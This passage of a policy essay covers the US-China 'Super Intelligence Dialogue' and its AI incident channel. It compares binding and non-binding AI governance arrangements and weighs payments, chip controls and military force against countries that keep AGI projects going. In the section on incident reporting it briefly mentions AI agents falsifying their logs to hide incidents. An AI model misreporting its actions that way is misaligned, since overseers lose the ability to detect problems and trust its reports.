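The United States and China, the two countries that any worldwide halt would need most, have agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but it had no starting date. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two governments hadn't said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other.

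On 11 November the two countries had established the dialogue but were still setting up the channel, according to the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but none of these steps limits what either country may build.

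Experts told VOA what a working channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

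Warnings could get lost at any of three stages. The company has to notice the incident, which is harder when agents falsify their logs, and report it to its government, which then has to tell the rival government. If each stage worked 70% of the time, the rival would hear of only about a third of incidents. It also couldn't tell a month without incidents from a month in which they were concealed. Governments would have some reason to conceal incidents, because an honest warning can reveal how capable a country's AI is and how poorly its developers control it. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

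Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought these limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, which might make a later agreement easier.

| | Binding? | What outsiders can verify | What happens to those who stay out |
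|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed agreement | It would bind members, but no country has adopted it | Chips and large training runs; research much less reliably | Sanctions and, in the last resort, force |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | No | Whatever each company shows its evaluators | Nothing |
| White House accord | No | Whether companies follow their own controls | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue | It sets no limits on AI | Very little, until the two agree on what to report | Nothing |

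The three existing arrangements coerce nobody, and none of them could stop a determined company or country. MIRI's proposed agreement might, but only because it threatens those who refuse.

### The last few countries

Before using force, a coalition could try paying a country to stop. Suppose one country carries on with its project after the others have halted theirs. Its future is worth 50 if it stops, 60 if the project succeeds, and 0 if the project causes a catastrophe. If the country puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, carrying on is worth 57, so it would want more than 7 to stop. The coalition may put the risk at 40%, which would make carrying on worth only 36, and so think the country should stop for nothing. But it could pay the country 8 without settling that disagreement, and the country would be better off by its own estimate. If the members' own futures were worth 1,000 in total,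 they would be paying 8 to avoid what they estimate is an expected loss of 400.

A reputation for paying would encourage other countries to start projects to be bought off, so the coalition would probably need penalties as well. Payment would also fail with a country that wanted AGI to protect itself from the coalition. MIRI's agreement has an advantage here over Amodei's entente, because the agreement's members would halt their own projects too. Unlike the leader in the three-actor example, countries that gave up their own most valuable projects would show that they believed in the danger, provided that outsiders could verify that they had stopped.

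Withholding chips would be the gentlest form of pressure. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and they depend on machines that only one Dutch company builds. A coalition that included these suppliers could prevent most countries from starting a large AI project, and it wouldn't have to attack anything they owned. Its power would therefore depend much more on which countries joined than on how many.

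Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but wide membership hasn't completely stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have them. North Korea left in 2003 and tested one three years later. Joining doesn't guarantee safety from attack, either. Iraq and Iran were both members when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

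If one AGI project could kill everyone, the coalition couldn't allow any exceptions and might have to consider attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Suppose an attack would certainly stop the project but had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, which the members considered half as bad as extinction. They should attack if they thought the project had more than a 5% chance of causing extinction. The country under attack might put that chance at 2% and see an unprovoked assault by most of the world. The agreement of 190 other governments would make the assault more legitimate than one by a single laboratory, and perhaps less likely to serve one actor's ambitions, but it would still be an attack on people who had never consented.

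Even this calculation would probably be too optimistic if the United States or China refused. Each has a large nuclear arsenal and could continue for a long time with the chips it already owned. No coalition of other countries could be confident of stopping either one by force, so both would have to agree before a coalition could do much about anyone else who refused.
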